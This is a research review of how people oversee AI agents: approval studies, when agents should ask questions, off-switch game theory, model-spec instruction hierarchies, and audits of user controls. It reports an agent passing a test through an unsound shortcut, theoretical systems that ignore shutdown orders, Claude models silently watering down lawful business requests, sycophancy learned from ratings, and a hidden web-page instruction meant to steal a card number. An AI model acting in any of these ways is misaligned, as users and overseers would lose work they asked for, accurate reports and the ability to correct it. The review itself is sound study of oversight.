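A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. The 39% is also not a general rate, because the share of faults fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and at least one participant made less effort because nothing was at stake.

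*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) began with a test in which 12 employees of a technology company could edit an agent's plan, watch it use a web browser and take over at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the users noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. The software had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at that moment.

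The researchers then redesigned the agent's record. The new display listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, set out the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the evidence. Another 12 people judged finished runs with the old display and the new one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, down from 271 with the old one. But the paper's percentages imply that they identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of green ticks may have reassured people. A study this small could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it shows that a record can become easier to read without helping people catch more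 errors.

### Where monitoring breaks down

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing what a system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works and intervening in time. In the agents they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work. As a result, overseers may be able to pause an agent without being able to tell when they should.

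The evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. The scientists examine the results and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents live, which shows how much an expert may need to review even without time pressure. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The right method was to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's numerical test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

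Reviewing every step an agent takes is rarely practical, especially during a run. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person monitoring the run live would have had to keep up with the messages while the plan was still changing.

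Overseers therefore need a few signals that they can judge quickly. The laboratory's lead researcher used one for a task about how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so their plotted positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But a signal like this reveals only some errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

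Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes such errors harder to catch. In the browser studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A reliable agent can make the bias worse, and so can a long run of harmless permission prompts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also notes that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

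The overseer's skill may also fade. Mitchell and colleagues claim more strongly that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and may then lack the knowledge to recognise a bad result or take over. Some of the best evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied Polish doctors before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool that points out growths. In colonoscopies done without the tool, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

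It is less clear that supervising agents has the same effect. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI for tasks such as writing an essay, or who describe their own loss of skill. Users might also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a page of search results is much easier than following a many-step plan as the agent carries it out. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but only studies that follow overseers for months could show whether their skills decline.

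### When adding a person helps

Human involvement does not automatically improve a result if the overseer can miss errors and introduce new ones. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to gain where people were better than the AI at the task and to lose where the AI was better.

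Few of these experiments resemble stopping a running agent. Most measured average performance on separate tasks, often with a person deciding whether to follow the AI's advice. Human oversight could still be worthwhile if it makes the average result slightly worse but prevents a rare disaster. But the pattern suggests that users should spend their attention on what they know better than the agent, such as which files a colleague still needs.

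### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

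These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A programmer's coding agent or a household's shopping agent will usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

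Ben Green had already challenged such requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when the system causes harm. Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

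One argument for requiring oversight by law is that other safeguards have limits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical measures. A law can also counter commercial pressure. Passi and Singh observe that the market often rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect, so builders may not provide good controls unless required to. Article 14 covers understanding and interpretation as well as the ability to stop a system.

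Green's objection is strongest where a company can comply by appointing someone and warning them about automation bias. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were similarly warned that passing the checks did not prove the code correct, and they still missed most of the hidden faults. The defence is stronger if regulators demand evidence that overseers catch errors. Such a demand would bring Article 14 close to part of what Green proposes, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* cautions that regulators will find it hard to turn the law's requirements into tests.

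### Who should have to make oversight work

Anthropic says it is too early to mandate specific ways for people to interact with agents. It argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals, but its objection to that rule is reasonable, since the testers in its later study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

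Mitchell and colleagues also consider frequent prompts a poor safeguard. They object that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, and they want developers to treat an overseer's needs as seriously as an agent's abilities. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that users can judge them together. Organisations that use agents could schedule breaks and regular practice without AI. Some of these measures deliberately add friction, because users may find it easy to ignore an agent that takes no effort to use.

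The two positions are compatible on several points. Anthropic also asks product developers to give users trustworthy information about what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it. They differ more on what would show that a user is able to intervene. Anthropic's main evidence is that experienced users interrupt agents more, which could happen even if oversight has not improved. Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that their full set of measures works for agents, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that make them rely on AI less.

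One of their proposals is for an organisation to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. If the overseer starts to miss them, the organisation could arrange a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a manager could reuse the results to judge staff performance. A household has no employer to run such a test, so the company behind the agent would have to do it, and would need the customer's permission to plant errors in the customer's work.

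## When the model stops to ask

A user who oversees an agent has to guess when to check on it. The agent can reduce this guesswork by stopping to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. This helps only if the agent asks about things that matter, and rarely enough that the user still reads the questions.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose a user tells an agent to email a file to Anna, but the address book contains two Annas, and the agent is 90% sure which one the user means. Say that sending a lunch menu to the wrong Anna does 1 point of harm, and sending her a list of salaries does 100. An answer from the user would remove the 10% chance of error, preventing an average of 0.1 points of harm for the menu and 10 for the salaries. If interrupting the user does 1 point of harm, the agent should send the menu without asking but ask before sending the salaries.

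Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a rule for language-model agents:

VoI(q) = E[V(b′)] − V(b), and the agent asks only if VoI(q) > c

Here b is the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action it could take given those beliefs. After the user answers question q, the beliefs become b′. The agent can't know the answer beforehand, so E averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probability. The burden on the user of reading and answering is c. The agent compares several candidate questions and asks the one whose expected benefit exceeds its burden by the most. It repeats this until no question's expected benefit exceeds its burden, and then acts.

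Many systems use a simpler rule: they ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so a system with a threshold of 85% would send both files without asking, and one with a threshold of 95% would ask before sending either.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) shows how to attach a statistical guarantee to a confidence-based rule. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

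The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers calibrate them on about 400 example tasks for which they know the right step. If they want the robot to be right 85% of the time, they find a cut-off that the right step clears in slightly more than 85% of the examples. In a new task, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one is left, it goes ahead. Otherwise it shows the options to a person, who chooses.

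This technique is called conformal prediction, and it guarantees that

P(the right step is among the options kept) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the user will accept, here 15%. The reasoning is short. If new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the right step will clear the cut-off about as often as it did before. If the person always picks the right step when the robot offers it, the robot's plan fails only when that step is missing from the list.

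In an office kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials and planned correctly in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the plan and a robot arm can still fail to carry it out. The guarantee does not require a good model, so the method still reached its target with GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were poorer, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

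The guarantee is harder to keep outside the laboratory. A personal agent's tasks change from week to week, so last month's calibration may no longer apply, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the person gives wrong answers. It also treats all errors as equally bad, whether the robot melts a microwave or fetches the wrong drink, so a user who wants fewer serious errors has to accept more questions about minor ones.

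Some later work keeps the statistical approach. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) applies conformal prediction to exchanges of several rounds, and *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) applies reliability bounds to groups of language models that must act or defer. Other researchers have gone back to the value of information, which takes the stakes into account.

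### Language models that weigh their questions

Dong and colleagues apply their rule by having a language model list what the user might want, assign each possibility a probability, and simulate how the user would answer a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers supplied the values, such as 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a correctly guessed animal. A deployed agent would have to estimate such values itself, for example how bad it would be to send the wrong file when handling someone's email.

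Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a user wants is to do something and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that takes this option into account. The agent estimates the value of asking and the value of acting now, including any later correction in the value of acting, and chooses the option with the higher value. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions. Acting without asking makes sense for a draft, which the user can still correct, but not for sending an email, which can't be undone.

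In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users in these experiments, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that tests with real people are an important next step.

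They also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when given more effort to think. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether the request was clear. A more capable model may therefore need a separate reason to ask, because it can't work out which Anna the user meant just by thinking longer.

### The off-switch game

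An agent that asks a clarifying question still decides what to do with the answer, whereas one that asks for permission hands over the decision. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would have a reason to give up a decision this way. They were concerned that a capable system might disable its own off switch, since it can't achieve most goals once somebody has turned it off.

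"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot considering an action worth U to a person. U can be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which. If the robot acts, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative, so the outcome is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. The expected value of deferring is therefore E[max(U, 0)].

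Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to this person is therefore never worse than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. This is another example of the value of information, in which asking has no drawback and the answer is always right. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person, and it does better by ignoring them if it expects them to make any mistakes.

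Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old experiment files. Deleting them is worth +10 if nobody needs them (a 60% chance) and −20 if a colleague does (a 40% chance).

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the files | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Leaves them alone | | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Defers to someone who blocks 76% of bad actions | 6 − 0.24 × 8 | 4.1 |
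| Defers to someone who blocks 13.6% of bad actions | 6 − 0.864 × 8 | −0.9 |

The last two rows use the best and worst block rates from the approval studies described earlier, on the assumption that the approver allows every good action. Asking the inattentive approver is still better than deleting the files without asking, but leaving the files alone is better than either. Asking is better than doing nothing only if the approver blocks at least a quarter of the bad actions. An agent that expects careless approval might do better with a milder action, such as archiving the files.

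### What the result depends on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where a machine should not defer to its user. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also found that if designers make a system less certain than its evidence warrants, it accepts correction more readily but does less useful work.

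In some cases, even a very small chance of human error removes the reason to defer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant that can either book a hotel for its user or ask first. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant does better by booking without asking when the error rate is above about 1.2%.

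An unreliable approver was a reason to stop in the example of the old files, but here it is a reason to go ahead. In both cases, the less reliable the system judges the person to be, the more it relies on its own prior estimate. That is reasonable if the estimate is sound, but people want an off switch largely for cases where the system's estimates are wrong, and a system with badly mistaken beliefs may calculate that it doesn't need to ask. Neth adds that listening is different from deferring. An assistant could use the user's answer as information and then book the hotel anyway.

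A programming mistake can have the same effect. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game), Carey (2017) considers a group of systems that try to learn a person's goals. One in ten of these systems has a plus sign in its reward function where there should be a minus. A faulty system calculates that carrying on is good whatever the person says, so it ignores an order to shut down. Programmers can hard-code obedience to that order, but this stops working if the system finds a route that avoids the point where the person can give it. Carey argues that safety should depend on one small, verified component rather than on every part of the system's beliefs and goals being right.

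The person and the machine may also have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but not both. Only the user can see which version is installed, and only the assistant can see which version the code is for. Matching code is worth +3 on the old version and +5 on the new one. Code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new one (−1), but code for the new version crashes the old one (−5).

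If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to act without asking in some cases, even when the user is perfectly rational. If it could tell the user whether the code was old or new, always asking would give an average payoff of 2.

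The example supports using prompts that explain what an action would do, since a person can make the better decision only if the agent shares what it knows. However, Garber and colleagues prove that adding limited communication can sometimes make the best policy defer less to the person.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also objects to the assumptions that the game is played only once and that giving feedback requires no time or effort from the person. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, and each request takes the user's time.

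One response to these objections is to stop relying on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a system separate scores for deferring to people and for keeping its off switch usable, and ranks both strictly above its task. The paper proves a limit on how likely the system is to violate these values, even if it has learned them imperfectly. A system built this way should defer in the hotel example, where one that only maximised expected value would not. But it should also defer to a careless approver, whose judgement the proof does not improve.

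### Why Claude Code stops

These results describe idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Researchers therefore have to measure whether these models ask when they should.

In 500,000 sessions analyzed for Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but Claude's own stops increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

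Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases, Claude was offering the user a choice between approaches. It was clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13% and seeking approval or confirmation in 11%. In another 21% it needed diagnostic information or test results, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. So at least 33% of the stops had little to do with what the user wanted, because Claude needed something it could not get by itself.

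Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude asks more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic suggests that this shows "some calibration about its own uncertainty". That is possible, but complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that stopped at random points would ask more often on them too. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. A model could also have learned to ask because users penalise a question less than a mistake.

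The study can't count the questions Claude failed to ask, and those may matter most. Most of the overreach in Yang and colleagues' tests crossed limits that nobody had stated, and the agent could probably have discovered them only by asking the user. An agent that asks about file names and then deletes a colleague's data without asking would still raise the count of clarifying questions.

The most common kind of stop, in which the agent asks the user to choose between approaches, may not draw out the user's independent judgment. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so if the agent marks one approach as recommended, the user may just pick it.

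### Asking less and asking better

Researchers can judge an agent's questions more directly when they control what information is missing. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks and separately measured how often and how well they asked questions. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions, so many of the extra questions had evidently achieved little. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by a further 13%. For the same demand on the user's attention, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others.

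The best time for an agent to ask a question may be a bad time to interrupt the user. If the agent asks which database to use after two hours of using the wrong one, the answer comes too late to save most of the work. But people need time to recover from a badly timed interruption, according to research cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supports several tasks at once. While an agent waits for that person's answer, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search for the missing information before asking, which takes time but leaves the person free to help with something else. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

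Dong and colleagues' version of the value-of-information rule assigns the same cost c to every question. If approval fatigue is real, that cost is too low, because each question also makes the user's later answers less reliable. In the example of the old files, too many questions about trivial matters could lower an approver's block rate below 25%, the point at which asking becomes worse than leaving the files alone.

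## Settings and standing instructions that users control

A user who keeps answering the same question can save the answer as a setting, which then applies to later sessions without another interruption. But the user has to choose the setting before knowing what will come up, and may not be able to tell whether it works. Researchers who audited YouTube's "Not interested" button found that it removed 11% of unwanted recommendations in one study and 88% in another.

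### What users can set in advance

| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The software adds the user's saved text to every new conversation | The model may misread the text or not follow it |
| Personality setting | The software usually adds text that the company wrote, for instance to make replies candid or friendly | The user picks a label without seeing everything it changes |
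| Memory | The software adds notes from earlier conversations, which the user can view and delete | A note may be wrong, out of date or out of place |
| Limits on accounts and tools | The software withholds access to, say, an email account or a payment card | A strict limit also blocks useful work |

Custom instructions, personality settings and memories change the text a model reads but not its weights, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them. Access limits work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. For example, an agent with no access to a bank account cannot pay a bill, even if it concludes that the user wants it paid. Users therefore have good reason to use instructions to control tone and access limits, such as the deny rules in coding agents, to control serious risks.

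OpenAI has warned ChatGPT users on its help pages that deleting a conversation does not delete any memory saved from it, so they have to delete both to remove the information. Deleting both still does not change a model that has already been trained on the conversation.

An accurate memory can also do harm when a model uses it in the wrong context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, describes OpenAI's example of a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant. If she later asks for a message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal her pregnancy. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to treat a single request as a lasting preference, or to tell users they have forgotten something when the models don't know whether they have.

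### Whose instructions come first

A model often receives instructions from several parties at once. OpenAI ranks them in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

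Root rules, which appear only in the Spec itself, rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions rank second, followed by those of the business customer that built the product (OpenAI calls it the "developer"), and then the user's. Guidelines rank last and are weak defaults that a model can drop when the context suggests it should. If two instructions have the same rank, the later one normally takes precedence.

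Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant and tells the model to discuss only travel. If a customer asks for shorter answers, the model gives them, because no higher-ranking instruction forbids it, but it won't help with a tax return, because the company's restriction outranks the customer's request. If a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the model to send the customer's card number elsewhere, the model should ignore it, because a web page has no authority. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed such hidden instructions among the ways a model can come to pursue the wrong goal.

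Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar order: Anthropic, then "operators" (its term for business customers), then users. It compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose instructions Claude should follow if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. Operators can widen or narrow what users may change, but they cannot turn Claude against users. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information if someone's life is at risk.

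OpenAI and Anthropic both let users change much of how their models behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. Under Anthropic's constitution, users can ask Claude for swearing or harsh feedback. They can also tell it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, if there are no signs of risk. Claude is meant to be more careful with requests that loosen its behaviour than with requests that tighten it.

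The companies differ more in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions that fitted OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that follows a ranking is easier for users to predict. A model with more room for judgement may cope better with unforeseen cases, but it also has more room to overrule the user.

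The October update gave users more say over side effects, such as an agent changing files unrelated to its task. The duty to control and report side effects used to be a root rule but is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference because users could already authorise such effects.

### Instructions that models quietly change

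These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the October version, that its models don't yet fully match the spec.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the request without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest rate among them was 13.8%, for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The two Claude models had their highest rate on legal work, at 70.8%, compared with an average of 19.9% for the others.

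AlShikh co-founded Writer, which competes with Anthropic to sell language models to businesses, and so has an interest in the result. Deciding what counts as an override also takes judgement, particularly in legal drafting, where an added condition might defeat the client's purpose or keep the contract enforceable. But the gap between the Claude models and the rest is too large to dismiss as noise.

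The models differ in many ways besides Anthropic's greater reliance on judgement, and the constitution forbids this behaviour, so that reliance may not be the cause. The constitution says Claude should object openly, and it counts a quietly watered-down answer as dishonest. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns, the model admitted in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a model may agree with an accusation just because the user keeps repeating it.

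Silent changes to a request are worse for user control than refusals. A user who is refused can rephrase the request or switch to another product, but one who asked for firm payment terms and received softer ones may sign the contract without noticing.

### What users ask for, show and endorse

Suppose a user writes an angry email to a colleague and tells an agent to send it. The user has always sent drafts unchanged, so both the request and past behaviour favour sending it. But the user might regret it the next day. A system can follow what users ask for, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would endorse on reflection, and here only the third is a reason to wait.

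OpenAI uses the angry email as an example in the new Spec. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reconsider. It must not treat a choice it expects the user to make as one they have already made. So the agent can suggest waiting until morning, but if the user still wants the email sent, predicted regret is not a reason to hold it back.

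That limit is sensible because the user can at least contradict a suggestion, whereas nobody can easily check a claim about what someone would endorse on reflection. A company could use such a claim to justify almost any behaviour it preferred.

Behaviour gives a system far more data than explicit requests do, but the data are harder to interpret. KIberblick reports that OpenAI wants its models to keep what a user said separate from what the models inferred, and that an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When a situation is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users can ask the model to argue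 from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses the user wants to hear it.

### A user who asks for criticism and rewards praise

A novelist might save the instruction "Criticise my drafts bluntly" but usually close the app after a harsh reply. The same novelist gives a thumbs-up to replies that praise a chapter, then pastes in the next chapter.

The saved instruction pushes the model towards blunt criticism in every conversation, but an adaptive system learns the opposite from the novelist's reactions. Its memory feature might record that this user likes encouragement, and if the company trains on ratings, the next checkpoint may be gentler with everyone. Training on ratings has already had this effect on a large scale. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened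 the signal "holding sycophancy in check".

Meanwhile, the novelist's setting is still set to "bluntly", so if the criticism becomes milder, the novelist may conclude that the drafts have improved and send one to a publisher too early. Without the setting, the novelist would have known to discount the praise.

Bhatt and Mayer leave open how a system should weigh the preferences it has learned against new signals when they conflict. In this case, the system should follow the novelist's explicit instruction. The novelist's reactions are ambiguous, because the praised chapters may have been better, or criticism may be unpleasant to read but still useful. The novelist can see and edit the instruction, but may never learn what the system has inferred. People also often write standing instructions because they don't trust their reactions in the moment.

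The instruction might still be out of date. The novelist may have saved it months ago and since discovered that harsh replies make writing impossible. The system can ask whether the novelist still wants blunt criticism and follow the answer. It should soften its tone without asking only if following the instruction risks serious harm, for example if the novelist seems to be in despair, and it should tell the novelist when it does.

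OpenAI's rule about inferred preferences leads to the same result within a conversation. But the rule would not protect the novelist if the company rewarded praise in training, because the next model could treat mild criticism as blunt and appear to follow the instruction.

### Audits of YouTube's feedback buttons

Recommender systems have offered controls like these for longer than chatbots have, and outside researchers have tested some of them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?* in 2022. Its researchers studied 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. The button looked the same to everyone, but depending on the participant's randomly assigned group, it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. The researchers measured how often YouTube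 then recommended videos similar to those the person had rejected.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending none |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons, saying it does not intend them to block whole topics or viewpoints. That is a fair point about the company's intent, but a user who presses "Not interested" on a war video probably expects fewer war videos, and the audit tested something close to that expectation.

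Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) reached a more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tried a single method on each account to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page, but it had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

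Differences between the studies help explain the two figures for "Not interested". The automated accounts had short, simple histories and pressed the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers had real histories and pressed it when they chose to. YouTube may also have changed its software between the studies. Together, the studies suggest that the button can work for someone who uses it persistently but does little for most people in ordinary use. In a survey by Liu and colleagues of 300 American YouTube users, 44% did not know that the button existed.

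The settings of a language model need the same kind of test. The same requests should be sent many times with a setting on and off, and people who don't know which is which should compare the replies. This is a better test than asking the model why it personalised an answer, which KIberblick suggests because the Spec requires an honest explanation. The model may not know, and OpenAI says its models don't fully follow the Spec. A company's usage figures are not enough either, because users in Mozilla's control group also pressed the button, even though doing so sent nothing to YouTube.

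### How giving feedback changes what people believe

People may feel that a control works when it has no effect. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) tested this with systems that appeared to learn but did not. All three experiments kept the system's accuracy at 80%.

In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. A system had supposedly marked the human faces in each image with boxes. Half the groups only said whether each result was right. The others also corrected it by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. Within each arrangement, the researchers told some people that the system would update between rounds and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. They told the rest that their answers were for quality control.

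Telling people about updates had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. But the people who were told rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average, slightly above neutral, even though the system used none of their feedback.

People who corrected the boxes thought the system had changed for the worse, compared with people who only judged the results. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. Their abstract also reports that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, as their earlier study had found. The statistical tests for this expanded experiment do not support that claim, because the effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance and there was no significant effect on trust. Two of the four groups came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign everyone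 at the same time.

The second and third experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system predicted each passage's subject and highlighted the five words that had most influenced the prediction. One group gave the system no feedback, a second corrected the prediction and rated the words, and a third could also choose different words. The second experiment had 144 online workers, and the third had 94 students, who saw the passages in varying orders.

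The kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment. But people in both experiments thought the system was more accurate in the third round than in the first, including those who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an update. They may just have grown used to the way the system chose its words.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differ because finding a face has a right answer, while choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as how quickly a person could spot an error. The experiments more strongly support the narrower claim that users cannot reliably judge whether a system is improving. Users thought the image system was getting worse and the text system was getting better, although neither had changed.

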